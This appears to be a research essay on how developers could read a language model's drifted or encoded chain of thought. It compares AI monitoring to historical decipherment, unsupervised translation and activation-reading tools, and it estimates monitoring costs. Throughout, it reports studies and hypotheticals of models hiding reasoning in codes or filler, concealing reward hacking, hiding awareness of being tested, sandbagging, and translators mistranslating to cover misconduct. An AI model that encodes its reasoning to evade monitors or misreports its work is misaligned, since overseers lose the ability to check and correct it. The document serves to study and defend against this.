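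The best clue was the number of repeated pairs of symbols. English repeats pairs of letters such as "th", and a coded version keeps many of those repeats. The cipher had 25 repeated pairs when read in the normal order, hardly more than the 20 that random shuffling produces. It had 37 when each symbol was paired with the one 19 places later. In a grid with 17 columns, moving 19 places means going one row down and two columns to the right, and the killer had written his message along those diagonals.

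Two people noticed the jump in 2015, but the solution took another five years. In May 2020, Jarl Van Eycke, who develops one of the main solving programs, proposed nearly the right layout, but the killer had made mistakes applying it, so the program returned nonsense. That December, Sam Blake and David Oranchak began running 655,088 rearranged versions through the program. One result contained "HOPE YOU ARE", "TRYING TO CATCH ME" and "THE GAS CHAMBER", surrounded by gibberish.

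Readable scraps often turn up by chance, but these resembled the killer's letters. Seventeen days before the cipher was posted, a man claiming to be the killer had also told a television programme that he didn't want to go to the gas chamber. The three men assumed that the three phrases (codebreakers call such guesses cribs) were correct, which gave them the meanings of 27 of the 63 symbols. The program then quickly deciphered most of the first nine rows. The men worked out the rest partly by hand, because the killer had skipped a symbol in one row and written some words backwards.

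Van Eycke's idea was close to correct, but a small irregularity in the text made the program miss the answer. An automatic monitor could fail similarly if it misjudges the structure of a model's encoding. A model is unlikely to reason along diagonals, but it might use two symbols for each word while the monitor looks for one word per symbol.

### How people and programs read lost languages

Someone deciphering a lost language may know neither the script nor the language, whereas a cipher usually hides a known language. The people who deciphered Linear B started out knowing neither. Archaeologists found the script on clay tablets at Knossos in Crete in 1900, and nobody could read it for 52 years. Peak Grizzly Publishing's *How Do You Decipher an Unknown Script?* (2026) notes that there was no parallel text like the Rosetta Stone's.

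*AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (AI Clambake, 2026) describes how Alice Kober, a classicist, and Michael Ventris, an architect, studied where each sign occurred and how words changed. A sign that often starts a word is more likely to be a plain vowel. Two words that differ only in their endings may be forms of one word, which suggests that the signs where they differ share a consonant. Ventris could therefore group signs by sound before he knew what any of the sounds were. He then guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns, such as "ko-no-so" for Knossos. With the sounds from those names, he could recognise other words as Greek.

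Scholars deciphered Ugaritic much faster, within a couple of years of the tablets' discovery in Syria in 1929. Its script was an alphabet of just 30 signs, and the language is closely related to Hebrew.

In 2010, Snyder, Barzilay and Knight repeated part of this work by computer. Their program matched Ugaritic words to their Hebrew cognates, which are words descended from the same ancestor, as English "water" and German "Wasser" are. Luo, Cao and Barzilay improved on it with a program that alternates between two steps, much like EM. First, a neural network learns to turn the spelling of each word in the lost language into that of its supposed cognate. A second procedure then finds the one-to-one matches that minimize the total difference between the network's spellings and the real words. The network then trains from scratch on the new matches, and the process repeats. The table gives the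 share of cognates that each program matched correctly.

| Test | Best earlier program | Luo, Cao and Barzilay |
|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic, only words with a Hebrew relative | 90.4% | 93.5% |
| Ugaritic, with unrelated words mixed in | 60.4% | 65.9% |
| Linear B, only words with a Greek relative | – | 84.7% |
| Linear B, matched against Greek names only | – | 67.3% |

In the last row, the program had to match 919 Linear B words against 455 Greek names, so about half the words had no match. A random guess among the names would be right about 0.2% of the time, so a score of 67.3% is impressive. But in Ugaritic, adding words that had no cognates lowered the newer program's score by 28 points. A drifted language in which a model had coined many new terms would be more like that harder test.

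The researchers also built a good deal of prior knowledge into both programs. They specified which known language to compare with, which Ventris had to discover. Snyder and colleagues also supplied a list of Hebrew prefixes, stems and endings, with every Hebrew word already divided into them. The newer program didn't need that list, but its design includes general facts about how languages change, such as that letters in related words usually stay in the same order. When Luo, Cao and Barzilay removed that rule, accuracy on the harder Ugaritic test fell to zero. When they removed the matching procedure instead, accuracy was 8.6%. For Linear B, they also adjusted the program for a ratio of about two Greek letters to each sign.

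The Ugaritic data contained 2,214 related pairs among 7,353 Ugaritic and 41,263 Hebrew words. Most words therefore had no match, so even a perfect score would not amount to a translation.

A related language matters so much because it helps a reader work out both how the signs sound and what the words mean. The right sound values have to produce familiar-looking words, and those words then suggest their meanings. English can play this role for an invented encoding that abbreviates English words, such as "rm" for "remove". If the encoding instead replaces whole words with arbitrary symbols, there is no spelling to compare, so these programs would have nothing to work on. A decipherer would have to use the grammar and subject matter, which would still be familiar.

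### The scripts that remain unread

Scholars can guess the pronunciation of much of Linear A, an older Cretan script, because Linear B borrowed about 60 of its signs. They still don't know what the words mean, partly because they know of no related language to compare it with. There are also far fewer inscriptions than in Linear B, and many of them are inventories, which reveal little about the language.

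In June 2026, AI Clambake reported that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed to have identified the language of Linear A as an extinct Semitic one. Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were then reviewing the claim. The article's author knows Di Mino socially. An earlier Semitic proposal, from 1957, never won wide acceptance. In August, Peak Grizzly Publishing still listed Linear A as undeciphered.

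A more detailed claim concerns the Indus script, from what is now Pakistan and northwest India. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that data scientist Siva Raj announced on November 24 that he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions with help from Claude. They assumed that most signs stand for whole words and that seal inscriptions are mostly names and titles. Claude identified what each sign might depict, such as a fish, and looked up the matching words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. Old Tamil gave the names that fit best.

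As a check, Raj scrambled the order of the signs and repeated the comparison. That is a weak test, because real inscriptions in any language have a regular order that scrambling would destroy. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, ran a better test by using the same code with Japanese, which nobody thinks the Indus people spoke. He found that the code could produce a Japanese reading of a seal too, so getting a reading can't establish that the method has found the right language.

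The main obstacle is that a typical inscription has only about five signs. In a list of names that short, a wrong reading will almost never produce a contradiction. The language is also unknown, there is no parallel text, and some researchers doubt that the signs record language at all. National Geographic compares the signs, on that view, to coats of arms or makers' marks.

Ancient Origins' *From Rosetta Stone to Rongorongo* also lists rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, among the writing systems nobody can read. Researchers generally assume that it records an older form of Rapa Nui, a Polynesian language that people still speak. But only about two dozen inscribed wooden objects survive, and knowing a probable relative of the language hasn't made up for having so little text.

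So far AI has mostly increased the number of claims about these scripts, with less effect on what anyone can read. It can easily produce a detailed decipherment of a short text, but the Indus case suggests that such a decipherment can be wrong in a way that only a well-chosen test reveals. A monitor's decipherment of a short passage of unfamiliar reasoning would need the same kind of test.

### Translation without translated sentences

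Living languages have much more text than lost ones. Researchers in unsupervised machine translation use this text to build translation systems from separate collections in two languages, without any translated sentences.

Unsupervised translation systems usually begin with word vectors. For each language separately, a program gives each word a position in space according to the words that occur around it, so that "salmon" ends up near "herring" and far from "logarithm". If speakers of two languages use words in similar ways, the two sets of vectors have roughly the same shape, and rotating one aligns it with the other.

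Suppose on a flat map of Welsh, "siarc" (shark) lies at (1, 0), "pennog" (herring) at (0, 1) and "eog" at (0.6, 0.8). On the English map, "shark" lies at (0, 1) and "herring" at (−1, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise puts both Welsh words on their English counterparts. It also moves "eog" to (−0.8, 0.6), where the nearest English word is "salmon". Real maps have hundreds of dimensions, and the program that matches them has no known pairs to start from. One way to find the turn is to have a second program try to tell the turned Welsh points from the English ones, while the first adjusts the turn until the second can't.

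This gives a rough dictionary. To get from words to sentences, researchers use back-translation. The system translates a real English sentence into bad Welsh, then trains on recovering the English from the Welsh. Because the target is always a sentence that a person wrote, the translations into English become more fluent even though the input is poor. The improved system then translates real Welsh sentences into somewhat better English and trains on recovering the Welsh. Repeating these steps keeps improving translation in both directions.

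Unsupervised translation works surprisingly well between closely related languages with plenty of text. In *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2018), Lample, Ott and colleagues reached 28.1 BLEU from English into French and 25.2 from German into English, a little below the 30 that Bansal and colleagues treat as usable. Unsupervised systems did far worse on Nepali and Sinhala, scoring below 1 from either language into English when Guzmán and colleagues introduced the FLORES tests for them in 2019. The next year, Liu and colleagues raised the scores to about 10 for Nepali and 8 for Sinhala with mBART, a model first trained on untranslated text in 25 languages.

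In *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (2020), Kim, Graça and Ney found that, across ten translation tasks, unsupervised systems performed much worse when the languages were dissimilar or the two collections of text covered different subjects. In every experiment, a system trained with 50,000 translated sentences outperformed the best system trained without any. Luo, Cao and Barzilay point out that these methods also don't work for ancient texts, because too little text survives to produce good word vectors.

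A private language that a model had drifted into would meet these conditions better than Nepali does. The model would produce huge amounts of text in it, and the language would probably keep much of English grammar. A developer could also remove the mismatch in subject matter by having an older model, whose reasoning is readable, work on the same tasks.

The method's weakness is that it can confuse opposites. Words such as "pass" and "fail" occur in nearly the same contexts, so their vectors lie close together, and a slight misfit between the maps can swap them. A monitor might then report a model's plan to fail a test on purpose as a plan to pass it.

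### Language models as codebreakers

Until recently, language models were mediocre at breaking codes. The best models solved fewer than half of the 2,358 decryption problems in CipherBank, a 2025 benchmark. In early 2026, Cryptiana (2026), a website on historical ciphers, posted a large number that encodes a word in the exponents of its prime factors. The number is 2⁵ × 3¹⁴ × 5⁹ × 7⁷ × 11¹³ × 13¹, and the exponents spell ENIGMA if 1 stands for A, 2 for B, and so on. The site noted that AI had failed at this simple task.

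By summer, however, models could break many cryptographic schemes. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks on the building blocks of modern cryptography. Five models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that already had a known practical attack, and between 6 and 12 schemes that had none. These tasks differ from reading an unknown code because the model is told exactly how each scheme works. But experts designed these schemes to resist attack, which would not be true of an encoding that arose by accident.

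Historical ciphers are a closer comparison. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, August 2026) reports that the model took 44 minutes to solve a cipher of 64 numbers by the seventeenth-century Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart. The key was the book in which the cipher appeared, whereas earlier solvers had looked for a table that turned numbers into letters. The cipher has two lines of 32 numbers each and follows a list of 32 numbered paragraphs. A number's position in its line gives the paragraph, its value gives the word within that paragraph, and the first letter of that word is the decoded letter. The decoded text is a rhyming prayer for King Charles II.

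The solution is convincing because the rule leaves almost no room for choice. Fable 5.1 also read a longer cipher of Urquhart's in the same way, using the pages of another book, and recovered all but nine letters. The Indus reading left far more room for choice, because one picture can suggest several words and Raj's team could consider each word in three languages.

In September, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to try to break any of the unbroken wartime Enigma messages on a specialist website. According to Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, Astra chose the message it thought most promising and suspected it was connected to a neighbouring one. It guessed that the text contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row, wrote software to simulate the machine and test this guess, and found the key. The historian Frode Weierud added in a comment that Claude Opus 5 had helped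 someone break another message, only 63 letters long, by guessing that it contained a frequently used signature. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) reports that Astra also solved a German radio message from the First World War. A list of known keys already existed for that cipher system.

Astra needed even less help with a letter that Napoleon's stepson sent to one of the emperor's marshals in 1809. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave Astra one prompt and one image and got the answer six hours later. Church told AFP that he had needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. Deciphering Waldispühl's letter had required her knowledge of old German.

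Most of these stories describe successes without giving the number of failed attempts. Jaff had spent months trying other models on an unsolved cipher without a verified solution, and steered Fable 5.1 away from the hardest puzzles. Astra chose its own Enigma message, whereas a monitor can't choose which chain of thought to read. The best evidence on this point comes from Satoshi Tomokiyo, who runs Cryptiana and keeps a list of unsolved ciphers. In October he told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September (Kitson, 2026, *'Mixed feelings' as AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*). He expects some of the rest to stay unsolved for years because AI has less relevant material to draw on.

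His explanation fits the solved cases. The models persistently tried many ideas, but in several cases they also found material outside the coded text, such as a neighbouring message or the book containing the cipher. A model asked to read another model's invented encoding would be as persistent, but it would have outside material only if the developer had saved it.

### What makes a text recoverable

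These cases suggest a rough order of importance. It is a judgement, because no two of them differ in only one respect.

| Condition | What its absence did | Would a drifting model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stable code | Enigma keys changed daily, so codebreakers couldn't simply pool messages from different days | Mostly, after release; less so during training |
| Enough text | The Indus script and Rongorongo remain unread | Yes for common words, no for rare ones |
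| A known language underneath | Linear A remains unread, though many of its sounds are known | Yes, if the code grew out of English |
| The right idea of how the code works | The Zodiac cipher lasted 51 years | Unknown |
| Known subject matter | Little harm to Copiale, which had plenty of text | Yes, because the monitor can see the task |

Stability comes first because without it, further text adds little. Volume ranks above a known language because a reader with plenty of text can test one language after another, as the Copiale team did, while knowing a probable relative of its language hasn't made Rongorongo readable. This second ranking is the least certain. Scholars can read Sumerian, which has no known relative, but they had bilingual texts and word lists in Akkadian. Without translations, nobody has read a large body of text in such a language. Goldwasser and colleagues' theory suggests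 this is possible, but their experiments used only tiny artificial languages.

A wrong idea of how the code works can block a solution completely, but unlike the other obstacles, it can be overcome with more ideas and more computing. Blake and Oranchak did this with 655,088 layouts, and language models have made it much easier.

Known subject matter comes last because a long text can be deciphered without it, but it is also the best substitute for length. A 63-letter Enigma message was broken once someone guessed the signature. A monitor is unusually well placed to use subject matter, since it can often see the user's request and the model's actions along with the reasoning. If a model always writes an unfamiliar symbol just before it deletes a log file, the action is a crib, or clue to the symbol's meaning. Symbols for plans that the model considers but never carries out are the hardest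 to recover this way.

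## Reading a code whose author can be questioned, and what it costs

If a model has drifted into a private dialect, its developer can ask it what the words mean, have it write as much more text as needed, rerun it with one word changed, and inspect its internal calculations. Scholars of Linear A can't question the Cretan scribes who wrote it or get more text from them. The developer's methods meet most of the conditions for decipherment that lost scripts fail to meet. But each method has a weakness, and the developer still needs a way to check the translation.

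### Fresh text and known answers

Fresh text is cheap to generate. By the earlier estimate, the rarest of 10,000 coded words occurs three times in about 300,000 words, or about 400,000 tokens, which would cost $6 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. The developer can also choose what the model writes about. If the model's word for "falsify" is rare, a hundred tasks about falsified records will reveal more about it than a million words of arithmetic.

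However, some words appear only in situations that are hard to stage. A model that recognises a task as a test may not reason as it would in ordinary use, so the developer could collect plenty of text and still lack the most important passages.

Every passage also comes with a question and an answer, and the developer can pick questions whose intermediate steps it already knows. Fang and Marks (2025) wrote 50 such questions for *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. One asks for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer it, a model has to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. Those names probably appear in that order in the reasoning, whatever the language, so the developer can use each one as a crib (known text that helps break a code).

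An answer doesn't show the reasoning that produced it, so a reader who knows the answer can invent reasoning that leads to it.

### Following a word through training

Copies of a model saved during training, like those of o3 that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, could also help a translator. The earliest copies write almost plain English, and each later one writes a dialect only slightly different from the one before. A reader that understands one copy should therefore need to learn only a few new usages to understand the next. A developer can also look for the first passages in which "scoreboard" refers to a grader, because the model may still have used both words for it there.

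Small errors add up along such a chain. If a reader carries 99% of the meanings correctly from each copy to the next, it has only 67% of them right after 40 steps. Giving the first and last copies the same tasks provides a partial check, since their reasoning should have much of the same content. All of this works only if the developer kept the copies, and outsiders usually can't get them.

### The model, or a copy of it, as translator

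The most direct method is to show the model a passage of its own reasoning and ask it to translate the passage into plain English. The model can evidently use the dialect, but it may not be able to explain it. Training rewarded it for reaching right answers, not for defining its terms, so if asked what "scoreboard" means, it may give the word's ordinary meaning.

Schulz proposes training a separate translator. The reasoner is the model whose text has become hard to read. The base model is an earlier copy, from before reinforcement learning, whose reasoning is still readable. The translator starts as a copy of the reasoner, so it begins with some ability to interpret the dialect. It receives a question, the reasoner's chain of thought and the reasoner's answer, and writes a new chain of thought. Its reward rises with the probability the base model assigns to this new text followed by the reasoner's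 answer. The reasoner and the base model stay fixed.

The reward is lower if the translation contains private notation, because the base model assigns that a low probability, or if it points to a different answer. But the reward doesn't measure whether the translation matches the original text. Suppose a model works out that B is right but picks C to seem less capable. The table uses made-up probabilities to show how the base model might rate two translations. Each translation's score is the natural logarithm of the product of its two probabilities.

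| Translation | Probability of the text | Probability of answer C after it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is right, but choose C to look weaker. | 1 in a billion | 99% | −20.7 |
| B is tempting, but C fits better. | 1 in a million | 95% | −13.9 |

The false translation is favored because the base model's training data contains far more honest mistakes than sabotage. A translator trained this way could learn to describe misconduct as honest mistakes.

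Schulz accepts that the reward may not capture what the reasoner was really thinking. He is encouraged that the translator cannot plan before it writes, since it may then report what it observes before it learns anything more sophisticated. He also suggests giving the translator the reasoner's stored internal calculations. To test the method, he would train a model to replace certain words and check whether the translator restores them, then move on to harder codes. He has published the design but no experimental results.

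A separate translator has practical advantages. The developer can run it only on text that needs it, while the reasoner keeps using whatever notation works best. The translator could also start from the base model, though Roger's experiment suggests it would have trouble learning a new code from untranslated text.

### Reading the activations

At each layer, a model's intermediate result for a token is a long list of numbers called an activation. The model's last step turns the top layer's activation into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to a lower layer's activation, which roughly shows which next tokens are most probable partway through the model's calculation.

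Fang and Marks trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a well-known code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, while still answering in English. The model got 72% of their 50 questions right. They then tried to recover its reasoning from the activations alone, using the lens to find the most likely word at each token and dropping repeats. A small model turned the result into a readable paragraph, and a larger model scored the paragraph's similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10.

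Although the model was writing in code, its later layers still represented the English words. Readings from layer 58 scored much higher than readings from layer 40, and keeping only the confident readings raised the score further. For a question about the president in 1905, the filtered output included the words "Roosevelt was indeed born New York City".

This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. ROT-13 is common online and simply swaps each English letter for another. The model also learned it from encoded versions of its own English reasoning, and the adjustment was small enough that it may have left most of the model's internal English in place. Fang and Marks warn that a code that emerges from reinforcement learning might not map onto English as neatly.

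A harder case is text with no meaning at all, such as rows of dots. Models can do some calculation while they write this filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tried to recover that calculation from two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to add the atomic numbers of two elements. The researchers applied the lens at every filler token, subtracted whatever was common to all examples, and ranked the remaining words. They checked whether the intermediate values were among the top two. Separately, they gave the top 50 words to Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the question or the answer, and asked what the model had been thinking about.

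| Task | Model | Found directly | Found by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one fact | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Add two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Add two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Find a letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Find a letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly. To see how much Sonnet was guessing, Brauer and colleagues replaced the two true numbers in the two-fact lists with random ones. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and from 90.0% to 28.2% for Kimi K2. Most of its success therefore depended on the true numbers being in the lists, though it could work out some of them from other words, such as the names of elements. The main limitation is that every target was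 a single number or name, whereas a reader would have to infer an intention to deceive from related words.

Anthropic's tool describes a model's activations in whole sentences. To build it, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Both learn to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. The method suits a code without a dictionary because no one has to supply correct descriptions.

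In one of their cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language.

The descriptions can also reveal thoughts that the text omits. On 10 of 16 evaluations, Opus 4.6's activations showed signs in more than 5% of transcripts that it believed it was being tested. On seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in open models. In 11.8% of the cases where a misleading hint had influenced an answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. In both studies, translating the text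 could not recover what it left out.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related tool that answers specific questions about an activation, or about the difference between two. A developer could run the same sentence through an early and a late copy of a model, then ask the tool what had changed about "scoreboard". Nobody seems to have published such a test on drifted reasoning.

### Telling a true translation from a plausible one

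The descriptions from Anthropic's tool often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, one description included a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens. They can check claims about the text, but not claims about the model's thoughts. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false, because nobody can rule out that the model was computing something like it.

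One way to check a translation is to translate the English back into the dialect and compare the result with the original. This catches a translator that leaves out half the passage, but not one that always turns "pass" into "fail" and reverses the swap on the way back. That translator reproduces the original perfectly while giving the monitor the opposite meaning. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that any consistent swap of meanings in descriptions of activations leaves the reconstruction score unchanged, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a monitor will read the descriptions correctly.

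A better test of a translation is whether it helps predict something the translator hasn't seen. The developer gives a second model the translation without its conclusion and asks it to predict what the reasoner did next. The prediction should be better than one based on the translation of a different passage. Schulz's translator receives the reasoner's answer, so the developer would have to withhold it from the translator for this test.

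Denamganaï's experiments show how demanding the test has to be. For each of about 95 conversations with two small open models, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that changed only one or two details. A judge then ranked the accounts using the activation descriptions. The score measures how far the evidence moves the judge from its performance with mismatched evidence towards perfection:

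gain = (score − score with mismatched evidence) / (perfect score − score with mismatched evidence)

Gain measures how far the right descriptions raise a judge's score from its level with mismatched descriptions toward a perfect 1, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.56 is a gain of 12%. The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when the same judge read the conversations themselves. Picking out which conversation a description belonged to was much easier, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. The descriptions conveyed the topic but lost most of the details, and a monitor often needs the details to distinguish checking a log from falsifying it. Even a developer with good activation tools therefore has a strong reason to decode the text itself.

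Denamganaï also tried to determine whether a hint had caused the model's answer, which the conversation doesn't settle. A simple classifier trained on the activations could often detect this, but the English descriptions never mentioned the hint. A detector built for one question may therefore catch something that a general translator leaves out.

The strongest evidence comes from changing a model's activations and observing its output. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and converted that edit into a change in the activation. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though the method succeeded only about half the time. Brauer and colleagues moved the activations at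 the filler tokens from one question to another. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer.

A developer can do something similar with words alone. If the model uses "scoreboard" to mean "grader", replacing "scoreboard" with "grader" should leave its later decisions about the same, and replacing it with "umbrella" should change them. Detecting a change from 20% to 30% in how often the model cheats takes about 300 runs with each wording. At 10,000 tokens a run and $15 per million tokens, the 600 runs for two wordings cost $90. But an unfamiliar word can disturb the model even if its meaning is right, and a word can mean something without affecting the decision the developer measures. A successful swap also shows only that the words are interchangeable in the passages tested.

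### An interpreter with something to hide

A model that is concealing a plan has no incentive to translate it honestly, an objection Schulz raises to his own design. A translator that starts as a copy of the reasoner may share its tendency to conceal, and might sabotage its own training. Starting from the base model reduces that risk, but the translator would then have to learn the dialect from scratch.

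One reply is that repeated checks can expose a lie. If an interpreter deliberately mistranslates one word, and each use has an independent 5% chance of failing a test, the chance that 60 uses all pass is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Repeated checks work well against a false dictionary, but badly against a single lie in the one passage where the model plans something harmful.

Another reply is that an interpreter can be trained without relying on it to confess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their tool may report honestly even if the original model would not, because its training rewards a full description of the activation. Some evidence comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal that it was doing so. The description tool started as a copy of that model, but its descriptions still mentioned the flaws.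 AI agents could use these descriptions to find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data.

Success depended on which layer was being described. Descriptions from a layer near the middle of the model revealed its knowledge of the flaws, while those from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reason for them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that readers built as fine-tuned copies can have blind spots for particular concepts, even if the activations contain them. The two halves of Anthropic's tool could also develop a private code between them. Denamganaï found signs of one in the tool for Gemma but not in the one for Qwen.

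Even a model with nothing to hide can be unable to report everything it has picked up when asked directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, about facts such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. The paper tried 32 ways of asking, and with almost all of them the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself.

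The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust self-translation, but less of a reason to avoid using it. Asking a model to explain its own dialect takes little effort and produces guesses that the developer can test on new passages.

### The daily cost

Most reasoning is still readable, so a developer doesn't need to translate all of it. A small model can score every chain of thought for legibility and send only the ones that look hard to read to a translator. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* supplies a grading prompt that the small model could use. It also includes a score for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. A developer could apply that score to the translation to catch omissions.

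If N is the number of traces a day and L is their length in tokens, then:

daily cost = N × L × (s + f × (a + r × b))

Here s is the screening price per token, f is the fraction of traces translated, a and b are the translator's prices for reading and writing a token, and r is the ratio of the translation's length to the original's. The formula leaves out the few tokens needed to write a legibility score and the small cost of having a monitor read the translation.

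A million traces a day, at 10,000 tokens each, come to 10 billion tokens. At an assumed $0.20 per million tokens, screening them costs $2,000 a day. If the translator costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, translating every trace adds $30,000 a day for reading and $150,000 for writing, assuming the translations are as long as the originals. Translating 1% of the traces adds $1,800. The table includes screening in every total.

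| Method | 1% translated | 100% translated |
|---|---|---|
| Text, translation as long as the original | $3,800 | $182,000 |
| Text, translation three times as long | $6,800 | $482,000 |
| Activation descriptions at 50 tokens per trace | $5,750 | $377,000 |
| Activation descriptions at every token | $752,000 | $75 million |

The second row covers terse reasoning like Astra's, which may need more words in plain English. The last two rows assume about 500 tokens per description, following Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and they sampled 50 tokens in their tests for evaluation awareness.

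Real prices may differ considerably, but the cost of monitoring relative to the cost of the reasoning itself should be more stable. At $15 per million tokens, writing the original traces costs $150,000 a day. Screening every trace and translating 1% of them adds about 2.5% to that cost, while translating all of them more than doubles it.

The cheap option has a serious gap because screening only catches text that looks odd. A legibility test would flag private shorthand but pass "Redwood wrote this test", even if one of its words had taken on a different meaning. Translating a random sample helps somewhat. If one trace in 10,000 contains a particular shifted meaning, a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one example and costs $5,400 to translate. The translator still has to notice that the word's meaning has changed.

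### Building the translator and waiting for it

Published training costs are small, but they are for models well below the frontier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a description tool for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, which is 576 chip-hours, or about $1,700 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Fang and Marks used about 125 chip-hours (25 hours on five H200s) to teach their test model ROT-13, not to build a translator.

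Nobody has published the cost of training a translator like Schulz's, so any figure is a guess. This estimate assumes 100,000 practice translations of 10,000 tokens each. At the prices above, running the translator and scoring with the base model would cost $0.21 per translation, or $21,000 in total. If updating the translator's weights costs another $21,000, training would cost $42,000. Testing 300 suspicious words by substitution, at $90 each, would add $27,000.

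| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an activation description | About 500 tokens | Measured |
| Training a description tool for a 27-billion-parameter model | 576 chip-hours | Measured, main stage only |
| Teaching a 70-billion-parameter model ROT-13 | 125 chip-hours | Measured |
| Traces a day and their length | 1 million of 10,000 tokens | Assumed |
| Share of traces that look odd | 1% | Assumed |
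| Token and chip prices | As above | Assumed |
| Building a text translator | $42,000 | Assumed |
| Testing 300 words | $27,000 | Calculated from assumed prices |

A new training run can change the dialect, so the developer may have to repeat this work. Doing all of it 12 times a year would cost about $830,000, compared with $1.4 million a year for screening everything and translating 1%. Repeats may be cheaper than the first attempt, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their tools transfer well between versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully. Whether it would be better to prevent the drift depends mainly on how much prevention reduces accuracy. Translation errors also lower detection, just as they do for rare languages.

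Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. At 50 tokens a second, a 10,000-token trace takes 200 seconds to write and another 200 to translate, if the translation is the same length. If only 1% of traces have to wait for translation, the average delay across all traces is 2 seconds, but each delayed task takes about twice as long. A translator that works in 500-token pieces while the model is still writing can finish about 10 seconds after the model does. However, shorter pieces give the translator less context for resolving an unclear word. If the translation is three times as long as the trace, keeping up would also take three translators working in parallel.

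A monitor can let the model keep reasoning during the delay and hold back only its actions. This is easy when the action is deleting a file, but harder for an agent that acts every few seconds. Training a translator took more than a day even for a 27-billion-parameter model, so a developer who wants to block actions in real time has to build and test the translator before releasing the model. If a new dialect appears after release, the developer can hold back actions that follow unreadable reasoning until a translator is ready, as long as such reasoning stays rare.

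## Keeping reasoning readable through training

If developers keep a model's language from drifting during training, they don't need a translator to read its reasoning. The simplest method is to add a small reward for writing in one language. More elaborate methods add a second model that has to make sense of the reasoning. Many of these methods act on how the text looks, which may be enough to stop a model from mixing English and Chinese but won't stop it from using "scoreboard" to mean a grader.

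### A reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek used the simplest method when it trained R1. As the developer's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains, training added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

total reward = reward for the answer + (words in the target language / all words)

Suppose a model solves the egg problem 80% of the time in pure English and 84% of the time in a mixture that is 70% English. The average reward is 1.80 for English and 1.54 for the mixture, so training favours English even though it is less accurate. If the language reward counts for only a tenth as much, the averages are 0.90 and 0.91, and training favours the mixture. The weight on the language reward determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for consistency.

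DeepSeek tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept language consistency steady, with mathematics scores about the same and coding scores slightly lower.

Other versions use a fixed penalty. *Think Natively* (2025) deducts a point unless a response's reasoning and answer are both entirely in the language of the question. *FEVO* (2025), which trains models for finance, deducts half a point unless Chinese or English makes up at least a set share of the response's tokens. The second rule suits monitoring better, since a bilingual monitor can read either language.

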